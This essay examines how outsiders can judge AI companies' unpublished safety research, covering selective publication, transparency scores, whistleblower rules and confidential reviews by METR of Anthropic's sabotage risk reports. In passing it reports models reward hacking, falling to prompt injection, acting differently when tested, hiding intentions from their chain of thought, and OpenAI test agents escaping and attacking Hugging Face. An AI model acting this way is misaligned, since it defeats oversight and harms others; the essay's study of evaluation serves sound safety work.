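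The companies led 2,077 papers in total. Sixteen companies led 60% of these, an average of about 78 each, while the other 135 that published anything averaged about 6. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the qualifying papers, although the company's papers received 39% of all the citations.

The sample behind these figures left out public companies such as Google and Meta, so it can't show whether start-ups publish less than older technology firms. Many start-ups have no safety research to publish. Others release their work in blog posts and technical reports, which the count may miss. Grasso notes that some people in the industry think a better question is whether companies release enough code, data or models for others to check their claims.

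The study also found almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's value and the number of papers it had led. Grossman's apple buyers would have marked down a seller who said nothing, but investors don't seem to mark down AI companies that publish little. They may be relying on private information that a donor or a regulator doesn't get, but investors can still be badly wrong. Ioannidis was an early critic of Theranos, a blood-testing company that reached a value of $9 billion without any peer-reviewed evidence for its technology and turned out to be a fraud.

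The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main AI models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company out of 100 on subjects such as training data, risk mitigation and effects on the economy. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers revised their criteria for the first time and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which finished in the bottom half. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. If the other two newcomers scored between 14 and 35, the remaining nine companies averaged about 47 to 52, so adding the newcomers may account for a third or more of the drop. The new criteria may account for some of the rest. But some companies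 clearly became less open. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its main model, Llama 4.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies usually disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks. They are much worse at explaining their methods, involving third parties and letting others reproduce the results. An outsider therefore often knows what a company found but can't check whether it is correct. IBM received 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, but the index doesn't score the quality of a company's safety research.

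A company can publish safety research and still disclose little about a particular model. Google DeepMind published its detailed safety case on scheming, but it did not release a basic six-page safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro until three weeks after first making the model available to the public. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports British lawmakers' complaint that the document had no substantive detail about outside testing. An outsider who counted the company's research papers would have thought it open, even though its model documentation made it look secretive.

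### Why a company might withhold a paper

Different motives remove different kinds of research, so they also distort the published record in different ways.

Competition gives AI companies a reason to withhold methods that work. Grasso explains that a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, but an AI company gains little from revealing a technical advance. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and although it patented part of the design, the rest of the industry used it for free. A company would have the same reason to keep a safety technique secret if it also improved the product, as RLHF did. But competition alone is no reason to hide a study just because its result is embarrassing.

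Concern for reputation leads companies to withhold bad news rather than good methods. The reports about Gemini comparisons are the clearest evidence of this motive, and the coverage of Claude 4 shows why a press office might worry.

Fear of lawsuits may also keep companies from publishing bad news, because a paper showing that a company knew about a danger could be used against it in court after an accident. There is little evidence that this affects publication, though Carlini's remark about legal hedging is consistent with it. The law can also push companies towards disclosure. Marinovic and Varas assumed in their model that the legal risk came from hiding bad news, and Stanford HAI notes that California and the European Union have passed laws requiring some transparency about the dangers of advanced AI.

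To prevent misuse, AI companies remove details that would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. They may also withhold research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check directly, because the same methods can make a model more capable.

Finally, a small or inconclusive result may be useful inside the company but not worth the month it would take to write a paper about it. This is probably the most common and least sinister reason for not publishing. Minor findings go unpublished for this reason whether they are good news or bad, although a team may be less willing to spend the month on a result that its managers would rather not see.

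Outsiders usually can't tell why a company kept a particular paper private, and the company can always give the most respectable reason. Its later behaviour gives some clues. If it feared misuse of a security flaw, it should be willing to describe the flaw once everyone has fixed it. If its staff had no time to write, it should be willing to release rough notes. A company that does neither probably had another reason.

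### Safety hoarding

Some people in AI safety worry about "safety hoarding", in which companies withhold important safety research, at least for a time, for commercial gain. A company might keep a technique to itself to advertise a safer product, or delay a worrying result until it is less likely to attract regulators. Other companies would then build powerful systems without the technique, and researchers elsewhere would waste time rediscovering it.

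Self-driving car companies offer a precedent. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), by Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues, concluded that these companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw their knowledge of safety as a competitive advantage. Knowing how to avoid crashes helps sell a self-driving car, so the comparison with AI companies works best for failures that their customers would notice.

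People who make the argument concede that it is partly speculative. They are confident that the large AI companies keep some safety research internal, because current and former staff have said so. They are much less sure why, and accept that most of it may go unpublished for lack of time or because the results are unexciting.

One objection is that customers don't pay for protection against catastrophe. A bank choosing a chatbot cares whether it gives wrong answers or leaks data, but has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of global disaster, since everyone else on Earth would share the benefit. On this view, a company would gain little by keeping research on the most serious risks to itself. The reply is that ordinary and serious failures overlap. If a model secretly uses its owner's computers for unauthorised tasks, this costs the customer money and may be a sign of something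 much worse, so customers would have a reason to pay a supplier that could prevent it.

A company can also gain more from publishing safety research than from withholding it. Publishing earns a reputation for safety, and waiting risks losing the credit, since other teams may find the same result within months. If outsiders demand that companies publish all their safety research, companies may respond by doing less of it or relabeling it as capability research.

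The argument would also be clearer if it separated withholding a technique that works from withholding evidence that a model is dangerous. The first mainly hurts other safety teams, who could have used the technique, while the second mainly hurts people who have to decide whether to trust the model. The evidence about Google DeepMind concerns unflattering results and commercially valuable techniques in general, so it supports the second worry better than the first.

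The most popular remedy for the problems caused by unpublished safety research is for companies to share it with each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help its members do this, which would reduce duplicated work. But regulators and donors outside the forum would be no better informed than before. They would also find it hard to check how much the members share, since the full text of their agreement isn't public.

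### What selection does to the published record

Even honest, careful papers can mislead as a group. Suppose a company completes ten safety studies, six reassuring and four adverse. Each reassuring study has a 90% chance of being published, and each adverse one has a 25% chance. On average, the company publishes 5.4 reassuring studies and 1 adverse study, and 3 of the 3.6 it keeps private are adverse. About 84% of the published studies are therefore reassuring, compared with 60% of all the studies.

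The bias comes from the difference between the two release rates. If the same company published only 20% of each kind, readers would see two studies out of ten, but on average 60% of them would still be reassuring. A company that withholds most of its work because its staff are busy can therefore give a fairer impression than one that publishes nearly two-thirds of its work but selects it by result. The motive matters to outsiders because lack of time tends to lower both rates, whereas concern for reputation lowers only the rate for worrying studies.

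Readers could correct the bias if they knew how much likelier a reassuring study was to appear. Call this ratio *k*. In the example, *k* is 0.9 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6. The correction uses odds, the number of reassuring studies for each adverse one:

true odds = published odds ÷ *k*

Dividing the published odds of 5.4 to 1 by 3.6 gives the original odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. But readers see only the published odds, and very different companies could have the same published record.

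| How much likelier a reassuring study is to appear (*k*) | Reassuring share of published studies | Reassuring share of all studies |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 84% | 84% |
| 2 times | 84% | 73% |
| 3.6 times | 84% | 60% |
| 5.4 times | 84% | 50% |
| 10 times | 84% | 35% |

Reading the published papers more carefully doesn't help outsiders account for selective publication, because even a sound paper doesn't show how many others the company did not publish. Waiting for more papers doesn't help either, since a thousand studies chosen in the same way would have the same bias.

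Readers could judge the published studies better if they knew how many the company had completed. If they saw 54 reassuring studies and 10 adverse ones, and knew that the company had completed 100, they would know that 36 were unpublished. The true reassuring share would be 54% if all 36 were adverse and 90% if all were reassuring. That range is wide, but it rules out the last two rows of the table, and the company wouldn't have to reveal any unpublished results. The company would still have to count honestly, and the total would leave out any study it avoided running because it feared the answer.

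An embargo can create a temporary version of the same bias. A hypothetical company completes six reassuring and four adverse studies a month, publishes the reassuring ones at once, and delays the adverse ones for six months. After a year it has published all 72 reassuring studies but only 24 of the 48 adverse ones, so 75% of the published studies are reassuring. After two years the figure is 67%, and it keeps falling towards 60%. But during a model's first six months, when people are deciding whether to use it, every published study of it is reassuring. The embargo that the Financial Times described at Google DeepMind applies to "strategic" papers, so it would have this effect only if reviewers tended to put adverse studies in that category.

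Once a model is on sale, outside researchers can test it and publish their results without the company's permission, which provides a useful check on the company's own studies. But they usually can't test a model before its release or see how the company trained it, and those who get special access may have to accept conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators publish, citing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

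Readers who don't know the release rates can still give more weight to published adverse findings. At the rates in the example, each published adverse study represents four that the company completed, while each reassuring one represents about 1.1. The exact weights depend on the rates, but an adverse study should count for more whenever the company was less likely to release it than a reassuring one.

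An adverse finding is more credible than a favorable one because the company had a reason to suppress it. Reviewers who don't want to publish a finding will probably look hard for mistakes in it. This doesn't apply if the company benefits from the bad news. A report that a model is dangerous can also advertise the model's power, as some people suspected of OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. A company may also be happy to describe a flaw it has already fixed, or one its competitors share.

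Companies may also publish mild adverse findings more often than severe ones. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 studies reveal minor problems and 20 reveal severe ones, and that the company publishes 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. Readers then see eight studies of minor problems and two of severe ones, although the company found equal numbers of each. A reader who knew that the company had published a quarter of its adverse studies could multiply by four to get the correct total of 40, but would estimate that 8 were severe instead of 20.

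## Judging by track record, people and products

Because AI companies choose which studies to publish, their papers are a biased sample of their research. Outsiders can also look at things a company controls less closely, such as its past work, the people who join and leave it, and the behaviour of its products. None of these shows the unpublished research directly, and some are easy to fake.

### Past work

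A track record is mainly evidence that a group's research is sound. A group whose results survived criticism five years ago probably still checks its work. The record is weaker evidence that the research is important, because a skilled team can choose a useless problem. It also doesn't show whether anyone in the group is working hard now. A track record is difficult to fake, since other researchers have read the papers, but an organisation can acquire one quickly by hiring a well-known author and listing papers that the author wrote elsewhere.

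Old papers also predict a group's future work less well once its team or direction changes. To use invented numbers, suppose a group's published work scored two standard deviations above the field's average, better than about 98% of the field. The best guess for its next project is that score multiplied by the correlation between past and future quality. If the same people continue the same research and the correlation is 0.6, the guess is 1.2. If half of them leave and the correlation drops to 0.3, the guess is 0.6. If the rest then switch to a new subject, the correlation might be only 0.1, and the guess falls to 0.2, barely above the average we would guess for a group with no history. MIRI's donors had this problem in 2018, when Soares invited them to judge a new programme by papers from an old one.

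A long period without results is also a track record. In 2023 two anonymous critics began assessing large AI safety organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with donors. When they criticised Conjecture's output, readers objected that the company was doing risky research, which usually fails many times before it succeeds. The critics replied that $10 million pays for 33 person-years at a generous $300,000 each, enough to try several approaches. If none worked, the critics would take that as strong evidence against the organisation.

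This is fair if the group made several separate attempts, but much less fair if it spent all the money on one project that was unlikely to succeed. It is also hard to apply to Conjecture, whose rules make secrecy the default for many new projects, because outsiders can't count its failures or be sure it had no successes.

### Who joins and who leaves

Researchers with good credentials are more likely to do sound work, and credentials are hard to fake. But they are a poor guide to whether the work is important, since clever people disagree about which research matters. They also can't show how a researcher spends the day.

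Hiring is weaker evidence than it looks, because new recruits usually haven't seen the secret work when they accept the job. They may be relying on the organisation's reputation, just as its donors are. It is better evidence that the research is worthwhile if people stay for years after seeing it, although they may also stay because the pay is high or because they have no publications to show another employer.

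Departures attract more attention, but several people can leave a safety team in the same year by chance. Suppose a team has eight members, each with a 15% chance of leaving in an ordinary year. The chance that four or more leave is only about 2%, so an outsider might reasonably suspect that something is wrong. Across 20 such teams, however, there is about a 35% chance that at least one loses that many people by luck, and that team will be the one that gets noticed. Colleagues also tend to leave together, often to start something new, which makes clusters more common than this calculation suggests.

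A person's reasons for leaving are more informative when leaving is expensive, because someone who gives up a lot of money probably believes what he is saying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*. Coxon could still be wrong about the research, and colleagues with the same access may have stayed because they disagreed with him.

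### What former staff may say

Former employees have seen the unpublished work, so they could help with all three questions, but their contracts often prevent this. A confidentiality agreement stops them from revealing technical details, which may be reasonable if the details are dangerous. A non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the organisation, even on the basis of public facts.

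OpenAI's agreements with departing staff caused a public dispute in 2024. The company had asked staff to promise not to criticise it, and its terms put at risk the equity of anyone who refused. After the press reported this in May, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. The dispute led to the "Right to Warn" campaign that June, which called for stronger rights for whistleblowers, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

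Non-disparagement agreements also make praise uninformative. If ten people leave and all have signed, outsiders will hear only favourable comments, whether nine admired the research or nine thought it was useless. Before giving any weight to a former employee's praise, an outsider should find out whether that person was free to criticise.

Companies now differ considerably in their use of non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced them in its severance agreements. Meta has enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies on how explicitly they state in their policies that non-disparagement agreements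 can't block safety warnings. Anthropic and Google got 9 out of 10, OpenAI got 7, and the other six got 0.

The institute also checked whether policies protect staff who report that their employer has deceived outside evaluators, suppressed safety test results or disclosed too little about risks. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored 10 for this, while OpenAI scored 2. These scores are for written policies, and Meta's treatment of Wynn-Williams shows that a good score may mean little in practice.

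California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who blow the whistle to the authorities. The employee's information must show either that the company has broken the law in question or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

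These laws should help regulators learn about dangers and violations, but they are much less help to a donor trying to judge whether a secret project is any good. A researcher who tells a donor that the project is badly designed isn't reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and a small nonprofit that trains no advanced models isn't the kind of developer the laws cover. In late 2026, national whistleblower protection was still only a proposal in the United States, though the podcast host Wiblin thought in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that it might attract large majorities in Congress. The Future of Life Institute found no framework for protecting whistleblowers in China.

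### What organisations report about themselves

Self-reports are easy to fake when nobody outside the organisation can see the work, and sincere ones can also be wrong. They are mostly evidence of effort, since a team usually knows what it has been doing even if it misjudges the results.

An admission of slow progress deserves more weight than a claim of success, because fewer organisations have a reason to invent one. Suppose half of all secret projects are going well, and 95% of these report good progress. Suppose 70% of the projects going badly also report good progress, because their leaders are optimistic or need money. A report of good progress then raises the chance that a project is going well from 50% to only 58%, while a report of slow progress lowers it to 14%. MIRI's admission of disappointing results in 2019 is an admission of this kind.

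This works only if successful projects rarely admit to slow progress. If self-criticism is common in the field, or if organisations learn that donors trust modest people, perhaps 25% of successful projects will also report slow progress. An admission then lowers the chance that a project is going well only to 45%, and a claim of success raises it only to 52%. An evaluator who thinks this describes the field should largely ignore both, as Larks did.

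A promise is a company's own report of what it will do, and recent promises have proved unreliable. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. Some have made pausing depend on what competitors do. The earlier pledges may have been sincere, but a donor or regulator who relied on them to predict the companies' behavior was misled.

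### Testing the products

Outsiders can examine a released model without relying on anybody's account. If it behaves well in difficult tests, the company probably has methods that work, at least on current models. Product tests are weaker evidence of effort, and they don't show whether a method will still work on much more powerful systems.

AI models can differ widely on safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8% of the time. Another measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts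 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against a model from Nvidia. Because Google's results differed so much between the two tests, an outsider who saw only one would have got the wrong impression of the company.

A company can't easily falsify a test that somebody else runs, but it can train a model to do well on tests the company knows about. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carries a report that OpenAI has found its newer models increasingly do this.

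Even a perfect test would show only how the model behaves, and several things could explain good behaviour. A low rate of reward hacking might come from a secret training technique, cleaner data, or a model capable enough to do the task honestly. The company may also have put a filter around the model or added a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users don't normally see. OpenAI and Google don't publish the system prompts of their deployed models. Anthropic publishes those for its Claude apps, though the programmer Simon Willison found that the published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Testers can avoid the apps' prompts by using the version of Claude that Anthropic sells to programmers, but that rules out only one of these explanations.

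Claude is also an example of how misleading the public explanation can be. In 2023 Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, with 58 principles totalling about 1,200 words. An outsider who studied Claude Opus 4.5 before January 2026, when Anthropic published a new constitution, would naturally have used the 2023 principles to explain the model's character. But Anthropic had also trained the model on an unpublished text of about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which became known as the "soul document". People outside the company extracted the text from the model, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was authentic.

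Anthropic's confirmation mattered because language models often make up plausible documents. Until then, outsiders couldn't be sure where the text came from. They still can't tell how much of Claude's behaviour it produced. Only Anthropic could find out, by training the same model without the document and comparing the two.

### When somebody else finds the same result

Outsiders can confirm a secret result years later if another team independently discovers and publishes the same thing. They can check the published version, and if the secretive group can prove that it had the finding first, outsiders learn that this part of its hidden work was sound. They may also learn how important the finding was, once other people start to use it.

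Suppose a group leaves a dated record of five secret findings with somebody it can't influence. Four years later other teams have published three of them, and nobody has found a mistake. Outsiders now have a track record for the group's hidden research, and it is a better guide to the rest of that research than papers from before the secrecy began. The other two findings could be wrong, or other teams could simply not have reached them yet. The record has to include every finding, because a group that wrote down fifty guesses could later show only the three that came true.

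Matching results don't prove that two teams used the same method. OpenAI didn't publish the full training method for o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek later released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, and Benaich (2026) counts it as having surpassed o1 in *The State of AI Report 2026*. This showed that another company could build such a model, but not that DeepSeek had found OpenAI's techniques. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing from o1 that the approach could work. Outsiders would have the same difficulty identifying a safety technique inside a product unless its developer eventually described it.

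### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Scorecards combine many of these signs into one grade. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4.

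The table shows the overall scores, the grades in two areas, and the number of safety papers the institute counted from 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | D | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F | 0 |
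| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | F | 0 |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart, and the index grades OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text.

Companies can raise their scores a lot by disclosing more. The indicator for technical safety research is a list of publications, so a company that did excellent research but published none of it would have an empty list. When the institute assessed whistleblowing policies, it gave no points where it had no information. Mistral says it has a formal policy but hasn't published it, and it averaged 0.5 out of 10. Google hasn't published a dedicated policy either, but it described its arrangements in the institute's survey and averaged 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic. Answering the survey is also one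 of the 37 indicators.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute had celebrated better participation in the previous edition as "a win for transparency" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), but xAI stopped answering this time. Mistral told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has a point, because people can download its models and examine them much more closely than they can Claude. But they can't learn from an open model how the company decides whether it is safe to release.

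This index also tries to grade conduct, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. One area includes the results of outside tests of the companies' models, and Alibaba Cloud did better there than its overall score would suggest. The experts also marked Meta down because its treatment of critics didn't match its policy. The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. That gap suggests that publishing alone wasn't enough to impress the experts.

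The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. A low grade may therefore mean that a company is careless, or only that it discloses little. A high grade is more informative, because the company has at least given critics something specific to challenge. Even so, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

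### Critics who ask the staff

Interviews can reveal things that an organisation hasn't disclosed. Two anonymous critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, one with more than four years' experience in technical AI safety and the other with no technical background, chose to critique organisations that received more than $10 million a year and had undergone little outside evaluation. They thought newcomers were choosing employers by prominence because most criticism circulated in private conversations that junior people didn't hear.

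The critics combined published material with private discussions with employees and other well-informed people. They named sources who agreed to it and described the role and experience of the others as fully as they could. They sent drafts to the organisation concerned and to people likely to disagree, and kept a log of corrections. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing the critiques would damage their careers.

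This method can provide evidence about effort and management that no paper would contain, but readers have to trust unnamed critics quoting unnamed employees. The critics sometimes relied on what they had seen themselves and couldn't say so without revealing who they were. Unhappy employees may be more willing to talk than happy ones, and three sources may all be repeating the same rumour. A critic could easily invent a source, though an organisation that saw the draft could at least dispute the source's claims.

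The critics judged research mainly by what an organisation had published, and compared it with good academic work. They would give credit for a negative result if the group had investigated the idea thoroughly and reported the result rigorously. A secretive group could get no credit for the same work. Its staff might tell an interviewer that the managers were disorganised, but they couldn't describe a successful experiment without breaking their promises of secrecy.

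### Why Larks stopped

Larks wrote his annual review for six years and then stopped. He explained that it took a lot of time, that he was busy, and that he had acquired many conflicts of interest. He had also written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that.

His other reason was that large donors had made small ones less useful. If large donors already support a big organisation, a small donor's $1,000 mostly saves them $1,000. If they have rejected it, a small donor who disagrees is probably wrong. And if an organisation is too small for large donors to have heard of it, Larks thought he probably couldn't help either.

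The weak point is the assumption that large donors have looked closely. Open Philanthropy, one of the two donors he named, had admitted that it wasn't vetting its grantees as thoroughly as it would have liked. The other was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. One reader replied that the reviews could now do more good, because large donors might read them and change their minds.

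Nobody has an easy substitute for judging research by track record, people and products. One person spent about 20 hours comparing nonprofits that work on the safety of superintelligent systems. They found thirteen, six of which were publicly asking for donations, and couldn't confidently rank the six. Knowing why large funders had supported one group and not another would have helped, but the funders had published little of their reasoning.

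## Reviewers who are allowed to see the private work

Outsiders who can't read an organisation's private research can rely on someone who can, as shareholders rely on an auditor who has seen a company's full accounts. In AI safety, that role belongs to a confidential reviewer, a person or body that examines unpublished work and reports a judgement to others. The committee that set MIRI's grants played a similar role for smaller donors, although nobody outside knew how much of the hidden research its members had seen.

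When a reviewer examines unpublished work in confidence, outsiders have to judge whether the reviewer was competent, saw enough and could speak freely, rather than whether the work itself is sound. This is easier to judge because it depends heavily on the terms of the review, which reviewers have begun to publish.

### How a confidential review works

The company under review usually chooses the reviewer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about reviewers' independence for this reason. Even an honest company can choose badly, because few people have the necessary skills and it will naturally prefer those who share its assumptions. Governments also choose their own reviewers. In 1993, American officials picked the cryptographers whom they let examine the secret Skipjack cipher.

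The company decides what the reviewer may see. A reviewer can check the documents provided but can't easily tell which ones are missing. Access also tends to come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover.

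Before seeing anything, the reviewer signs a confidentiality agreement, which could prevent them from reporting something alarming. The agreement may also stop them from sharing the work with colleagues in their own organisation. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now works inside Anthropic, but METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see that team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects secrets but leaves fewer people to spot mistakes.

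Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. METR doesn't take payment from companies for such assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a reviewer who wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften criticism.

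The company usually gets to read the reviewer's draft. It may be able to correct facts, remove confidential details, comment on the tone or block publication. OpenAI has sought control over what evaluators publish and time to fix problems before a report comes out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for other problems it lets a company announce the solution on the day the public first hears of the problem.

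Several stages of writing and approval may therefore separate what the reviewer found from what the public reads. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Readers can't compare the public version with the private ones. The best substitute is a list of what the reviewer saw, what the company refused to show and what the company removed from the report.

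### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has provided much of that information about its review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of its successors.

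According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of its own internal review, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind an internal decision that Opus 4 was not yet dangerously autonomous. The review took about ten weeks. METR also asked whether Anthropic could confirm each of ten assumptions, including one about whether anyone had seen the model deliberately perform badly during training. The public can read the assumptions but not Anthropic's answers.

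Anthropic had to correct at least one of its answers to METR. Before Opus 4 replies to a hard question, it can write out its reasoning in a passage called a chain of thought. Anthropic's argument relied partly on these passages, because a model that was planning sabotage would probably reveal it in them. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out while still having them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

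This is the best evidence in the review that confidential access can make a company's claims sounder. The public couldn't have found the mistake, because the relevant facts about training were private. Anthropic later published some information about the same pressure when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so outsiders could then partly check METR's account.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over a related claim, that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and so a secret plan would show up somewhere. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task, because training could instil it as a habit that needs no written reasoning. A model might also learn to recognise tests without ever saying so, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence. METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't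 capable enough to do much with such a habit.

METR also thought Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided which kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model. What a model can sabotage depends on the company's precautions. If a company took none, even a fairly weak model might be able to corrupt some training data.

METR rated 16 claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its final review raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft of the review had raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of these before publication. Improving the report was part of the review's purpose, but the final counts alone would make the company's original reasoning look better than it was. METR avoided this by publishing both sets of counts.

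#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was fair, and whether any of the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one another, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing had been removed elsewhere. METR accepted that the missing details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

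Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. It covered Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and its description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR used this information to judge whether a sudden jump in ability was likely and whether the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public report saying that it had shared such information, so readers know which part of the verdict they have to take on trust.

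METR had to take some of it on trust too, including the computing estimates, which it couldn't directly verify. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to the ten questions, in case the company had misrepresented something, but had done only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. If only one employee in five would have recognised a false answer, a single interview had a 20% chance of exposing it, while ten would have had an 89% chance.

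The confidentiality agreement also entitled Anthropic to check the review before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would look only for leaks, and Anthropic asked for no changes. This informal understanding worked well for a mostly favourable review, but it would be harder for Anthropic to honour if the verdict were damaging.

#### The later reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, and again saw the unredacted text. METR (2026) covers two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. When METR published its review, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version in content, though not word for word. A reader who compared METR's review with the public report available at the time could therefore have been looking at the wrong version. METR explained the difference and promised another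 review if the final changes affected its opinion.

In May, METR (2026) used the same procedure for a chapter on the danger of Claude automating AI research. Reviewing successive drafts lets the company fix mistakes sooner, but readers then have to check which draft a favourable verdict refers to.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR had ten weeks to review Anthropic's first report, a finished argument. Its next major case was an emergency, and it had much less time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigate on its premises.

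The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the two nonprofits released jointly. The investigators had two days at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back for two more in early August and another two in mid-August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the period the reviewers could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had asked for one of these, on whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. That was a fair question, but the answer might make the company look better.

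The agreement left out much of what a regulator would want to know. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of the company's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July, but that was outside the agreed period.

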